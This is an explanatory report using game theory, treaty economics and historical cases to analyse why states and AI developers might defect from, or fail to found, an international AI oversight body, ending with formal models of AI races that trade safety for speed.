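# Founding an international AI oversight body when each developer has an incentive to defect

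## What the body would do and why each party would rather stay out

An international AI oversight body is a proposed organisation with authority to set rules for frontier AI development, check whether developers follow them, and respond when they do not. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the time, and frontier developers are the companies or state laboratories that build them. The case for such a body rests on dangers that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) names easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. A country's own rules give it little protection from such a disaster if a developer in another country causes it. But each developer, and each state, may do better still if the others submit to the body while it carries on as before.

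### What an oversight body does

Most proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give an International AI Agency the same three jobs: writing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research while sharing access and benefits. A standard might apply when the computation used to train a model passes a threshold. Several jurisdictions already have such thresholds, at around 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). States might eventually let the agency's auditors run tests inside their data centres.

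An inspector's findings must then have consequences. For a first breach, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests mandatory remediation and closer monitoring; a party that ignored these would presumably have to face a harsher penalty. A treaty would set out the rules. In the nuclear case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the commitments and the IAEA verifies them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats legal obligation, institutional authority and verification, in combination, as the defining features of a binding regime.

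The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) divides authority between a technical body, which maintains the limits on AI development, and an executive council, which approves challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites). Any council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block a rule it disliked. The veto weakens the oversight body, but quite plausibly neither country would join without it.

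Most international work on AI involves none of these powers. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unanimously adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, while companies kept releasing more powerful systems at an increasing pace. A forum, such as the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, brings companies, governments and academics together to talk, but its discussions don't bind anyone. A scientific panel produces an agreed account of the evidence and can warn governments that a kind of system is dangerous, but it can't require them to act.

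A voluntary pledge comes closer, since a party does promise something. But that party also interprets the promise, judges its own compliance, and can withdraw without asking anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, classes such a public statement as a relatively weak commitment device, in which a party that breaks its word risks its credibility and perhaps some other social penalty.

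### Companies race, and so do the states that host them

The most important parties are the handful of companies that build or aim to build the most capable AI systems, and the two governments that can regulate most of them. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China. A treaty would bind the governments, which would then have to bind the companies. Taiwan also matters because it makes most of the world's AI chips. The list of parties may grow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people) in 37 countries. They also think better algorithms will likely let actors build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, on widely accessible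 hardware in the long run.

Among companies the dilemma works through speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, supposes that coming first pays more than coming second, and coming second more than third. One company cuts its spending on safety testing in order to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, so they cut too. At the end everyone stands roughly where they would have stood anyway, with riskier products. In the worst case the cutting goes on until victory is barely worth having. (The analysis treats companies as caring only about profit, which its authors do not believe; they use it as a worst case, and they leave open whether an AI race would turn out this way.)

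Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not competed by cutting safety to the same degree. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability law and market pressure have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. A government can raise the minimum standard for every firm in its territory at once, so that behaving well doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage against domestic rivals.

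Governments, though, also have rivals, and most worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, according to Just Security, because innovation might move elsewhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard objection to any moratorium on superintelligence, which is that both superpowers might be better off if both stopped, yet each would gain by continuing. The paper gives the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which responded to a 2025 call for a prohibition by pointing to Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than 53 billion dollars of investment. The think tank argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

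So the remedy that works inside one country depends on a government that is itself afraid of falling behind. Competition between companies can also merge with competition between states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races broke out between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Purely corporate races arose especially when governments gave companies broad autonomy and ignored the risks. Such exercises show that a pattern is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

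### The payoff table

Economists and philosophers model this kind of trap with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to betray each other. Here the players A and B can be two developers or two states. Each chooses either to hold back, which means accepting limits on its AI development and keeping to them, or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

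| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If each chooses sensibly, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

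The figures are illustrative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma arises whenever each party ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and holding back alone. Even if B fully trusted A to hold back, B would still do best by racing.

Suppose a party that races alone has a fair chance of losing control of what it builds, which lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 2 for that party.

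| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A holds back too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A races too, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either may leave to chase a hare.

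If A assigns probability p to B holding back, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p > 1 + p, that is, when p is more than one half. With the payoffs in the first table, racing is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is more than 3p for every possible p, so A would do better to race however confident it was that B would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because even the winner risks a war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and, on the only reading that fits their text, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state that held back. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same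 is more than one in nine. But this result depends on the payoffs they assume. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world at little risk to itself would raise the lone racer's payoff from 2 to, say, 50, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

They also give a less reassuring example. A US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. It considers a Chinese military advantage at least as bad as a loss of control, so it builds despite the risk. If it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, it would stop by the same reasoning. Roussel and colleagues similarly argue, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that pausing is in a state's own interest when it thinks the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the prize.

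What an oversight body must do depends on which game the parties are in. In an assurance game, inspections can provide most of what is needed, because a state that can see its rival holding back does better by holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, accurate inspections are not enough, because B does better by racing even when it knows that A has kept the rules. The body also has to change the payoffs. A 3-point penalty for racing alone would lower the 5 to a 2, turning the first table into the second. Sharing the benefits of AI among members would raise the 3. Early warning of a violation might raise the 0, since a party that learns in time that it alone is holding back can stop before it loses much.

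One party that wants to win strongly enough is also enough to make the outcome worse for both, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through for the general case. If A has the payoffs in the first table and B has those in the second, A races whatever B does. B would gladly have held back, but B knows A's payoffs and so races as well.

Each side's beliefs about whether the other wants to race therefore matter a great deal, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a government intent on racing. They still fear that talk of a race could push China into one.

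### Refusing to join, cheating and leaving

The tables combine several decisions into one. A state first decides whether to join an agreement (participation) and then, if it joins, whether to obey it (compliance). It can defect by refusing to join, by joining and cheating, or by joining and later leaving.

Members would cheat in secret, so inspection is the natural remedy. Inspectors can do nothing about a state that never joined, because it hasn't agreed to inspections. Refusing to join is public, and so is leaving, but a member leaves after the others have already slowed down in reliance on the agreement. Intrusive inspection makes cheating harder, but it can also make membership less attractive, particularly to a developer or government with secrets to protect.

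In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players have a third option, staying out, with a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A rational player then takes part only if it expects the other to cooperate. Weak inspection could therefore reduce membership in a treaty as well as compliance, since states that expect to be cheated will not sign. But the model assumes that both players get the same middling payoff when either stays out, which does not fit AI. A state outside the agreement keeps its data centres running, and if the others hold back, it gets the defector's payoff of 5.

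The leader in the race has its own reason to refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety work, and negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Katzke and Futerman reply that if rivals can steal the research, the lead will not last, and if they cannot, they have a motive to attack the project before it succeeds.

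### Free riders, and who founds the body

With more than two parties, each is also tempted to be a free rider, benefiting from the others' contributions without making its own. For example, ten households might share a private lane full of potholes. Every £100 that a household gives towards repairs produces £300 of benefit, spread evenly among them, so the giver gets £30 back. Giving therefore leaves a household £70 worse off than keeping its money, whatever the neighbours do. But if all ten give, each is £200 better off than if nobody had.

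The neighbours could found a residents' association with the power to collect dues and take defaulters to court. But someone would have to draft its rules, pay the solicitor and knock on doors, and the association would serve households that did none of this just as well as those that did. Each household would like the association to exist but would rather someone else set it up. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because people can also free ride on the institution that would stop free riding.

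Enforcement has the same free-rider problem. In the public-goods experiments that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reviews, free riding took over after several rounds. Cooperation became stable once players could pay to punish free riders, but the net gain was low and came only after many rounds. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about institutions for populations of AI agents, uses scientific peer review as its example of a shared good that individuals have little reason to supply, and suggests that reviews should themselves be reviewed. Someone would have to do that work too, so the same problem can recur.

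Founding an AI oversight body would take years of diplomacy, and the founders would also have to pay inspectors and lose trade to sanctions. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors first, to show good faith, would take a risk on behalf of everyone else. It helps a little that there are few leading powers. When a group needs a few volunteers and is small enough for each member to predict what the others will do, the volunteers may well come forward. Neither the United States nor China can assume that the other will found an effective body without it, though smaller states can more easily wait and see.

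The lane comparison understates the harm a single defector can do. If one household refuses to pay, the other nine are still £170 better off each than with no repairs. In both tables above, however, a party that holds back alone gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would get from an open race. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses dilemmas of this type, and his main example is disarmament, where a lone holdout could subjugate everyone who had laid down their arms. States that believed a lone racer might come to dominate them would want every capable power inside the agreement before they limited themselves.

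No binding international body of this kind appears to exist, so the evidence on how to found one is indirect. Formal models show what follows from a set of assumed payoffs but cannot establish what the actual payoffs are. Laboratory experiments test whether real people will pay for a common authority, with small sums at stake. Earlier treaties involved real states and high stakes, but they often covered things like missiles, which are far easier to count than AI capabilities. The behaviour of AI developers and governments is the most direct evidence, though the record is short and partly self-reported. Technical work can establish that an inspector would catch a certain violation, but not whether any state would let the inspector in.

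## When an agreement can enforce itself

In the payoff tables each party chooses once. In practice governments and companies would decide again every year whether to keep to the rules, knowing how the others had behaved. No outside authority could make a powerful state obey. One state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the loser to accept the court's punishment. An AI agreement between states would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in its own interest to join and obey. The threat of retaliation can sometimes achieve this even in a prisoner's dilemma.

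### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Suppose two states repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 5 for racing alone). Each state follows a policy called a grim trigger, which means it holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races in every later round. If one state cheats, the other takes L rounds to find out and respond.

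States also care less about later payoffs than about earlier ones. A discount factor δ of 0.9 means that a payoff due next round is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now. A state that keeps the rules for ever receives a stream worth 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 a round for L rounds and 1 a round afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

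At a discount factor of 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the agreement holds if cheating goes unanswered for six rounds but fails at seven. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) derives an equivalent condition for continuous time. He says that it makes no substantive difference whether the policy is a grim trigger or a milder one such as tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move. His delay includes the time a state needs both to detect the cheating and to respond. A state that had halted its AI programme would need time to restart it, and that time counts towards L.

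The longest tolerable delay is shorter if the AI race may end before the retaliation comes, for instance because one side builds a system that decides the outcome. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending each round, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on the agreement. A payoff due next round then counts only if the race is still on, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Since 0.72² is 0.52 and 0.72³ is 0.37, the longest tolerable delay falls from six rounds to two. If a round is a year, an inspector has two years instead of six.

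Even two rounds may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that cheating doesn't affect when the race ends or who wins it. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, where a faction that takes power can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal, so that none can retaliate. If a developer could do the same with a secret AI project, it would have no reason to fear the grim trigger.

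Inspectors can also make cheating less profitable while it lasts. If a developer had to cheat on a small scale to avoid notice, and so earned 4 a round instead of 5, the condition would become δ^L ≥ 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement would then survive a delay of up to ten rounds.

The states also might not carry out the threat. After a violation, both are supposed to race forever and get 1 a round, but they could get 3 by forgiving each other, so a state that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. Game theory's "folk theorems" hold that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that these results assume the parties cannot renegotiate, when in reality they often do. Two players can solve this problem, for example by requiring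 the cheat to hold back alone for a while before the agreement resumes, so that the victim gains from insisting on the punishment. Barrett writes that with three or more players, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation.

### Who joins when staying out pays

Retaliation deters members from cheating, but a state must first decide to join. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) model that decision in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Four players have 20 units each. Every unit a player contributes to a common fund pays 0.4 units to each of the four, so a contribution returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. Without enforcement, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 20 units.

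The players can set up an organisation that punishes any member who contributes less than everything. They first say whether they are willing to join. Those who are willing then vote on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against stops it. Outsiders do not have to contribute, but they still receive 0.4 of every unit the members put in. The payoffs below leave out the small cost of running the organisation.

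| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

Two members would do worse than with no organisation. Three would do better, with 24 rather than 20, though the outsider would end up much better off than the members.

If the agreement also has an entry-into-force threshold of three, it binds nobody until three players have joined. Each of the three then stays in, because if it pulled out, the agreement would lapse and it would get 20 instead of 24. The fourth player stays out, because it gets 44 outside and would get only 32 inside. Universal membership would produce 128 units in total, compared with 116 with three members and 80 with none, but the threshold doesn't bring it about. The threshold also doesn't determine which player stays outside, a position all four would like.

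With a threshold of four, each player gets 32 if everyone joins and 20 if anyone stays out, so all four will join if they expect the threshold to hold. But if one refuses, the other three can get 24 each by amending the agreement and going ahead without it, compared with 20 each if they keep the threshold. A player who expects them to amend it will refuse to join. Kosfeld and colleagues show that an organisation of all four can be an equilibrium if its members would reject a smaller, profitable one, and most of the organisations that people formed in their experiment included everyone. An agreement can also fail to form because each player expects someone else to vote against it, in which case voting in favour makes no difference.

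An AI agreement could require ratification by specific states as well as by a minimum number of states. A treaty that came into force only after both the United States and China had ratified it would not commit either country to holding back alone. However, either could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

An outsider in this game adds nothing to the fund but cannot harm the members, whereas a single AI developer that kept racing outside the agreement could. The game also assumes that the organisation can punish its own members. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, complain that economists' term "self-enforcing" is misleading here because it refers to whether membership is stable, not to how members enforce the agreement once it exists.

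### Wide membership and weak rules

In the four-player game, the organisation always requires members to contribute everything. Real negotiators choose how much to demand, and Barrett has studied how that choice affects membership. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives a worked example of his model with ten identical countries that suffer from the same pollution. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country 0.25q²/2, so each further unit costs it 0.25q.

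A country acting alone cuts pollution until the next unit would cost more than the 10 the country gains from it, which happens at 40 units. If k countries sign an agreement, each counts the gains to all k members, so it keeps cutting until the next unit would cost more than 10 × k, which happens at 40 × k units. Each new member therefore raises every member's required cut by 40 units, while countries outside the agreement still cut only 40.

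| Members | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

An agreement is stable if it is both internally and externally stable. Internal stability means that no member gains by leaving, so a member's payoff in an agreement of k countries must be at least an outsider's payoff when there are k − 1 members. External stability means that no outsider gains by joining, so an outsider's payoff with k members must be at least a member's payoff with k + 1. An agreement of three countries is stable because a member that left would still get 4,600, and an outsider that joined would go from 6,200 to 5,600. With four members, the agreement is unstable because a member can raise its payoff from 5,600 to 6,200 by leaving. Full cooperation would raise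 the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 200,000. The stable agreement raises it to 57,200, which is about 12% of the possible gain.

In this model, when one of four members leaves, the other three cut their efforts from 160 units each to 120, which hurts the country that left. The threat is believable because cutting back is then best for the three, but the penalty is too small to keep the fourth country in.

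Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable agreement could include anywhere from no countries to all of them. However, the FAO reports that when many countries share the problem, most sign only if full cooperation would achieve very little more than each country acting alone. The more an agreement could add, the more a country tends to save by leaving it. Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) reports that research on climate agreements almost universally finds that coalitions are either small or shallow, which he calls the small coalition paradox.

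A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that a treaty works. Barrett points out that free riding can persist even when every country has joined, because they may all have agreed to do too little. An AI treaty might attract nearly every state by limiting only training runs larger than any being planned. But for problems whose total cost falls as more countries take part, Barrett prefers a broad, shallow treaty to a narrow, deep one.

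The model is less discouraging for AI than for climate change. In the worked example, a stable agreement has two or three members however many countries there are, and if only two countries share a problem, both sign. An agreement among two or three states would be almost useless for climate change, but it might cover most of frontier AI development today if they were the right states. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms let many more countries build dangerous systems.

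Some economists think the pessimism comes from the definition of stability. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, note that the literature uses two competing concepts. They had shown earlier that, in certain circumstances, countries can divide the costs of full cooperation so that no group would want to reject the deal. Whether a country gains by leaving depends heavily on what the others do next. In the table's ten-country example, a country that left would get 3,800 instead of 20,000 if the other nine stopped cooperating altogether, so it would never leave. If the nine carried on, it would get 32,600. Stopping would leave each of the nine 12,800 worse off, and Barrett objects to theories that rely on such punishments, which nobody would have an interest in carrying out.

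He also argues that a treaty that can keep its members from leaving needs no further penalty to make them comply. The worst a member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty that deters leaving will also deter cheating. This seems right for violations that everyone can see. It works less well for AI, because a state that leaves openly alerts its rivals at once, while a state with a secret project may benefit from their restraint for several more rounds. The delay in detection remains a problem even if every capable state has joined.

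### A long future makes for hard bargaining

Patience helped in the repeated game because a patient state gives more weight to future retaliation. Fearon accepts this but argues that patience also makes an agreement harder to reach. States must settle on a treaty before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always many possible treaties. Two states might both prefer any of them to a race and still disagree about which one to sign. For instance, the leader might want to freeze AI development at present levels, while the follower might want to catch up first.

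He models the negotiation as a war of attrition. Each state prefers a different one of two possible deals, and both go without the benefits of agreement until one gives way. In his numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and the states discount the future by 10% a year. In the equilibrium with the most delay, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is a year. In his model, the average wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so at 5% a year it doubles to two years, and the chance of agreement within the first year drops to 39%.

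A patient state has more to gain from better terms, since it expects to live under them for a long time, and it loses less by waiting. Fearon concludes that states may find it harder to agree on building an institution the stronger and more durable they expect it to be. A state that thinks there isn't much time has more reason to sign quickly, but also more reason to cheat. The 20% yearly chance that the race ends would cut the average negotiation from a year to about four months, but it also shortened the tolerable detection delay from six rounds to two.

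His best historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not indefinitely match American military output, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but he expected the other side to tire first. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly advises building a lead in AI and then negotiating from strength. In the model, the state that suffers less without an agreement holds out longer and tends to get its preferred terms, so a government that believes it is winning has a reason to wait.

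With more than two parties, a state that holds out risks being left out of a deal among the others. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when negotiating the Single European Act. But Fearon notes that the threat works only against states that an agreement can do without, and an AI treaty could hardly do without the United States or China.

The attrition model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise. When Fearon considers bargaining over many possible compromises, he finds long standoffs in some equilibria and not in others, so theory does not settle whether to expect them. He offers historical examples rather than a systematic test. It is better established that patience helps enforcement than that it hinders agreement.

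He also warns that the history of diplomacy can make enforcement look easier than it is. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate it seriously. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not talk at all. The serious negotiations that historians study are therefore mostly ones where the parties already thought they could enforce the result, so accounts of them contain many quarrels over terms and little worry about cheating. For example, serious US–Soviet bargaining over a test ban in the early 1960s ended with a ban on atmospheric tests, which each side could easily detect for itself.

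### What an institution can add, and the worry about relative gains

The political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known case for international institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that states are self-interested and that nobody can compel them, but argued that institutions are still useful to them. As Fearon summarises the argument, institutions collect information about how states behave, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives states a reputation to protect. Their rules define what counts as a violation. Bringing many issues together in one institution makes losing the others' trust more damaging, and it makes bargaining easier because a state can concede on one issue in return for something on another.

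In the repeated game, which is only a rough guide, an oversight body that cannot punish anyone could still rescue an agreement by shortening the detection delay from seven rounds to six. A clear definition of a forbidden training run would also save time, because members could not spend a year arguing over whether a violation had occurred.

Realists, who see competition for power as the main fact of international politics, reply that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. The rival could later use its extra strength against the first state. Joseph Grieco raised this relative-gains objection against Keohane in the 1980s.

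Suppose each state counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 1.5, or 1.5. Racing alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing, and mutual racing is worth 0.5. The condition for restraint becomes δ^L ≥ 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the agreement survives only two rounds of undetected cheating instead of six. In the assurance game, a lone racer got 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if each state counts more than a third of its rival's payoff as a loss, mutual restraint is worth less than 2 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If each state counts all of its rival's payoff as a loss, neither can gain from cooperating.

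Fearon thinks scholars have applied the relative-gains objection too freely. Hard bargaining over shares isn't enough to support it. At least one government must fear that the other will use its larger share for military threats or economic extortion, and the states must be unable to divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. He finds little evidence of such fears in Grieco's own case, trade between the United States and Europe.

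AI is a harder case for Keohane's side than trade in ordinary goods. Governments openly expect AI to bring military power, so the fear that Fearon found missing from trade talks is plausible here. Ordinary retaliation also fails when present gains shift future bargaining power, because the injured party may by then be too weak to retaliate. An agreement that froze the present balance would reassure the state that is ahead, but the state that is behind might not accept it. An oversight body can tell each state what the other is doing, but it can't guarantee that either will use an advantage with restraint.

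### Paying, penalising and excluding

If membership isn't attractive enough, the founders can pay reluctant states to join, penalise those that stay out, or reserve some benefits for members. Each of these measures places a burden on someone, so the second-order free-rider problem can affect them too.

Side payments can bring the outsider into the four-player agreement, but they can't keep all four members in it. The outsider gets 44 and would get 32 as a member, so it needs at least 12 to join. The three members would gain 8 each if it joined. If each paid it 5, they would keep 27 each and the new member would have 47, so all four would be better off than before. But any of the three who pay could then quit, let the others carry on, and collect 44. No division of the money removes every member's incentive to quit, because the four would need at least 44 each, or 176 in total, and the organisation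 produces only 128.

Barrett likewise finds that compensation alone has almost no effect on how much countries can cooperate under a treaty they must enforce by threats they would really carry out. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, compensation mostly turned the problem of making rich countries cut their own emissions into one of making them pay poor countries to cut theirs. Payments can still help by making it fairer to penalise a poor country for staying out.

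Nordhaus adds that payments can destabilise a coalition. Suppose three regions divide 300 units by majority vote, starting with 100 each. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. The third has an incentive to offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. An AI agreement that shared out computing capacity or profits could have the same problem. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from full obligations but otherwise prefers a single common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, because it leaves less to negotiate.

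Nordhaus's own remedy is to penalise outsiders. Members of his proposed climate club would each adopt policies that put a price of, say, $25 on every ton of carbon dioxide, and would charge a uniform tariff of about 2% on all imports from non-members. He finds that a tariff based on the carbon content of each product would do little to attract members. The United States, for example, generates a lot of carbon dioxide by burning coal for electricity but exports less than 1% of that electricity.

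Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year by staying out of a club that every other region had joined. Staying out would also raise its annual emissions by about 800 million tons, causing $16 billion of damage to other countries. Each ton does $25 of damage worldwide, about $4 of it to the United States, which would therefore make cuts costing less than $4 a ton anyway. If the cost of further cuts rises steadily from $4 to $25 a ton, skipping them would save the country a little over $8 billion a year after subtracting the added damage to itself, slightly less than it would lose from the tariff. According to Nordhaus, fairly low tariffs would secure high participation for carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions in his model do very little.

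These results come from a simplified economic model with 15 regions, and Nordhaus himself compares the club to physics in a vacuum. But the model does address a weakness of most punishments. In the repeated game, members punish a cheat by racing, which also hurts them. A modest tariff can benefit the countries that charge it, so they have less reason to back down. The tariff also penalizes outsiders through trade, where they have a lot to lose whatever happens to the climate.

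That advantage depends on the outsider not retaliating. A small club has limited trading power and may provoke retaliatory tariffs, which is one reason Nordhaus would change international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. In a similar model, Bourany (2024) finds that a climate club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. Barrett is more doubtful about trade penalties in general, because they often harm the countries that impose them. He thinks they were credible in the Montreal Protocol mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside it. When a credible penalty is large enough, though, no state stays out, so the members never impose it and nobody is harmed.

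A 2% tariff would be a weak deterrent in an AI race, because a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would hardly stop racing to save $10 billion a year. Refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders would hurt them more, and would also slow the development that worried the members. The companies and countries that sell the chips would bear the cost, and each would profit by continuing to sell while the others stopped. Drezner (2000) finds that multilateral economic sanctions usually fail this way, with private traders evading them and governments resuming trade. His results suggest that the main weakness of sanctions is enforcement rather than bargaining over terms.

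Founders can also reserve some benefits for members. In the four-player game, an outsider would join for a benefit worth more than 12 that it could not get elsewhere, and if every member received the same benefit, none would want to leave. Unlike a side payment, the benefit has to be new value that exists only because of the organisation. The main benefit of AI restraint, a lower risk of disaster, would not work because outsiders receive it too. Access to advanced models or chips might work, since members can withhold it. But a state that is ahead would be giving its rivals some of the capability that keeps it ahead, which is what governments concerned with relative gains worry about. Members would also have to refuse access to outsiders who were willing to pay for it.

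Penalties and reserved benefits become stronger as membership grows, because a larger group controls more trade and has more to withhold. Barrett observes that, with trade sanctions against outsiders, each country prefers to join once a significant number of others have, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to join then resembles an assurance game. An entry-into-force threshold suits this situation because it can delay the penalties until enough countries have joined to make them effective. Someone still has to write the rules and recruit those countries while the club has little to offer or threaten. Nordhaus considers both a grand founding conference and a small group that invites others later, and says it is unclear which would come first.

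## Models of an AI race and of the choice to join an agreement

The models described so far would apply almost as well to a shared fishery as to AI, because they leave out some features of an AI race. A developer may be able to go faster by taking less care, a disaster caused by one developer could ruin all of them, and the leader has different incentives from its pursuers. Researchers who include these features still disagree about whether rivals would agree to stop, mostly because they assume different payoffs.

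### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of a race to the bottom in developing superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues. In the model, teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

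Suppose two teams each think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.2, the other can cut its safety to zero to catch up. The leader must then keep its safety just below 0.2 to stay ahead, which makes the chance of disaster about 80%. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

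If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, because a higher level would reduce its chance of winning too much and a lower one would make winning too dangerous. Two evenly matched teams would abandon nearly all their precautions if they knew how close they were. A team that knew it was far ahead could be more careful, but large leads are less common than small ones in this example.

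The model doesn't show that inspections would do harm. It includes no agreement, so the teams learn about their rivals' capabilities rather than their compliance. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down. But an oversight body that published a ranking of developers' capabilities might make a close race more dangerous.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the question of information, studying how much contestants invest in safety when their capabilities differ and are not fully known to them. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers for the findings, shared by their own model, that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the contestants are almost level and that restraint becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage.

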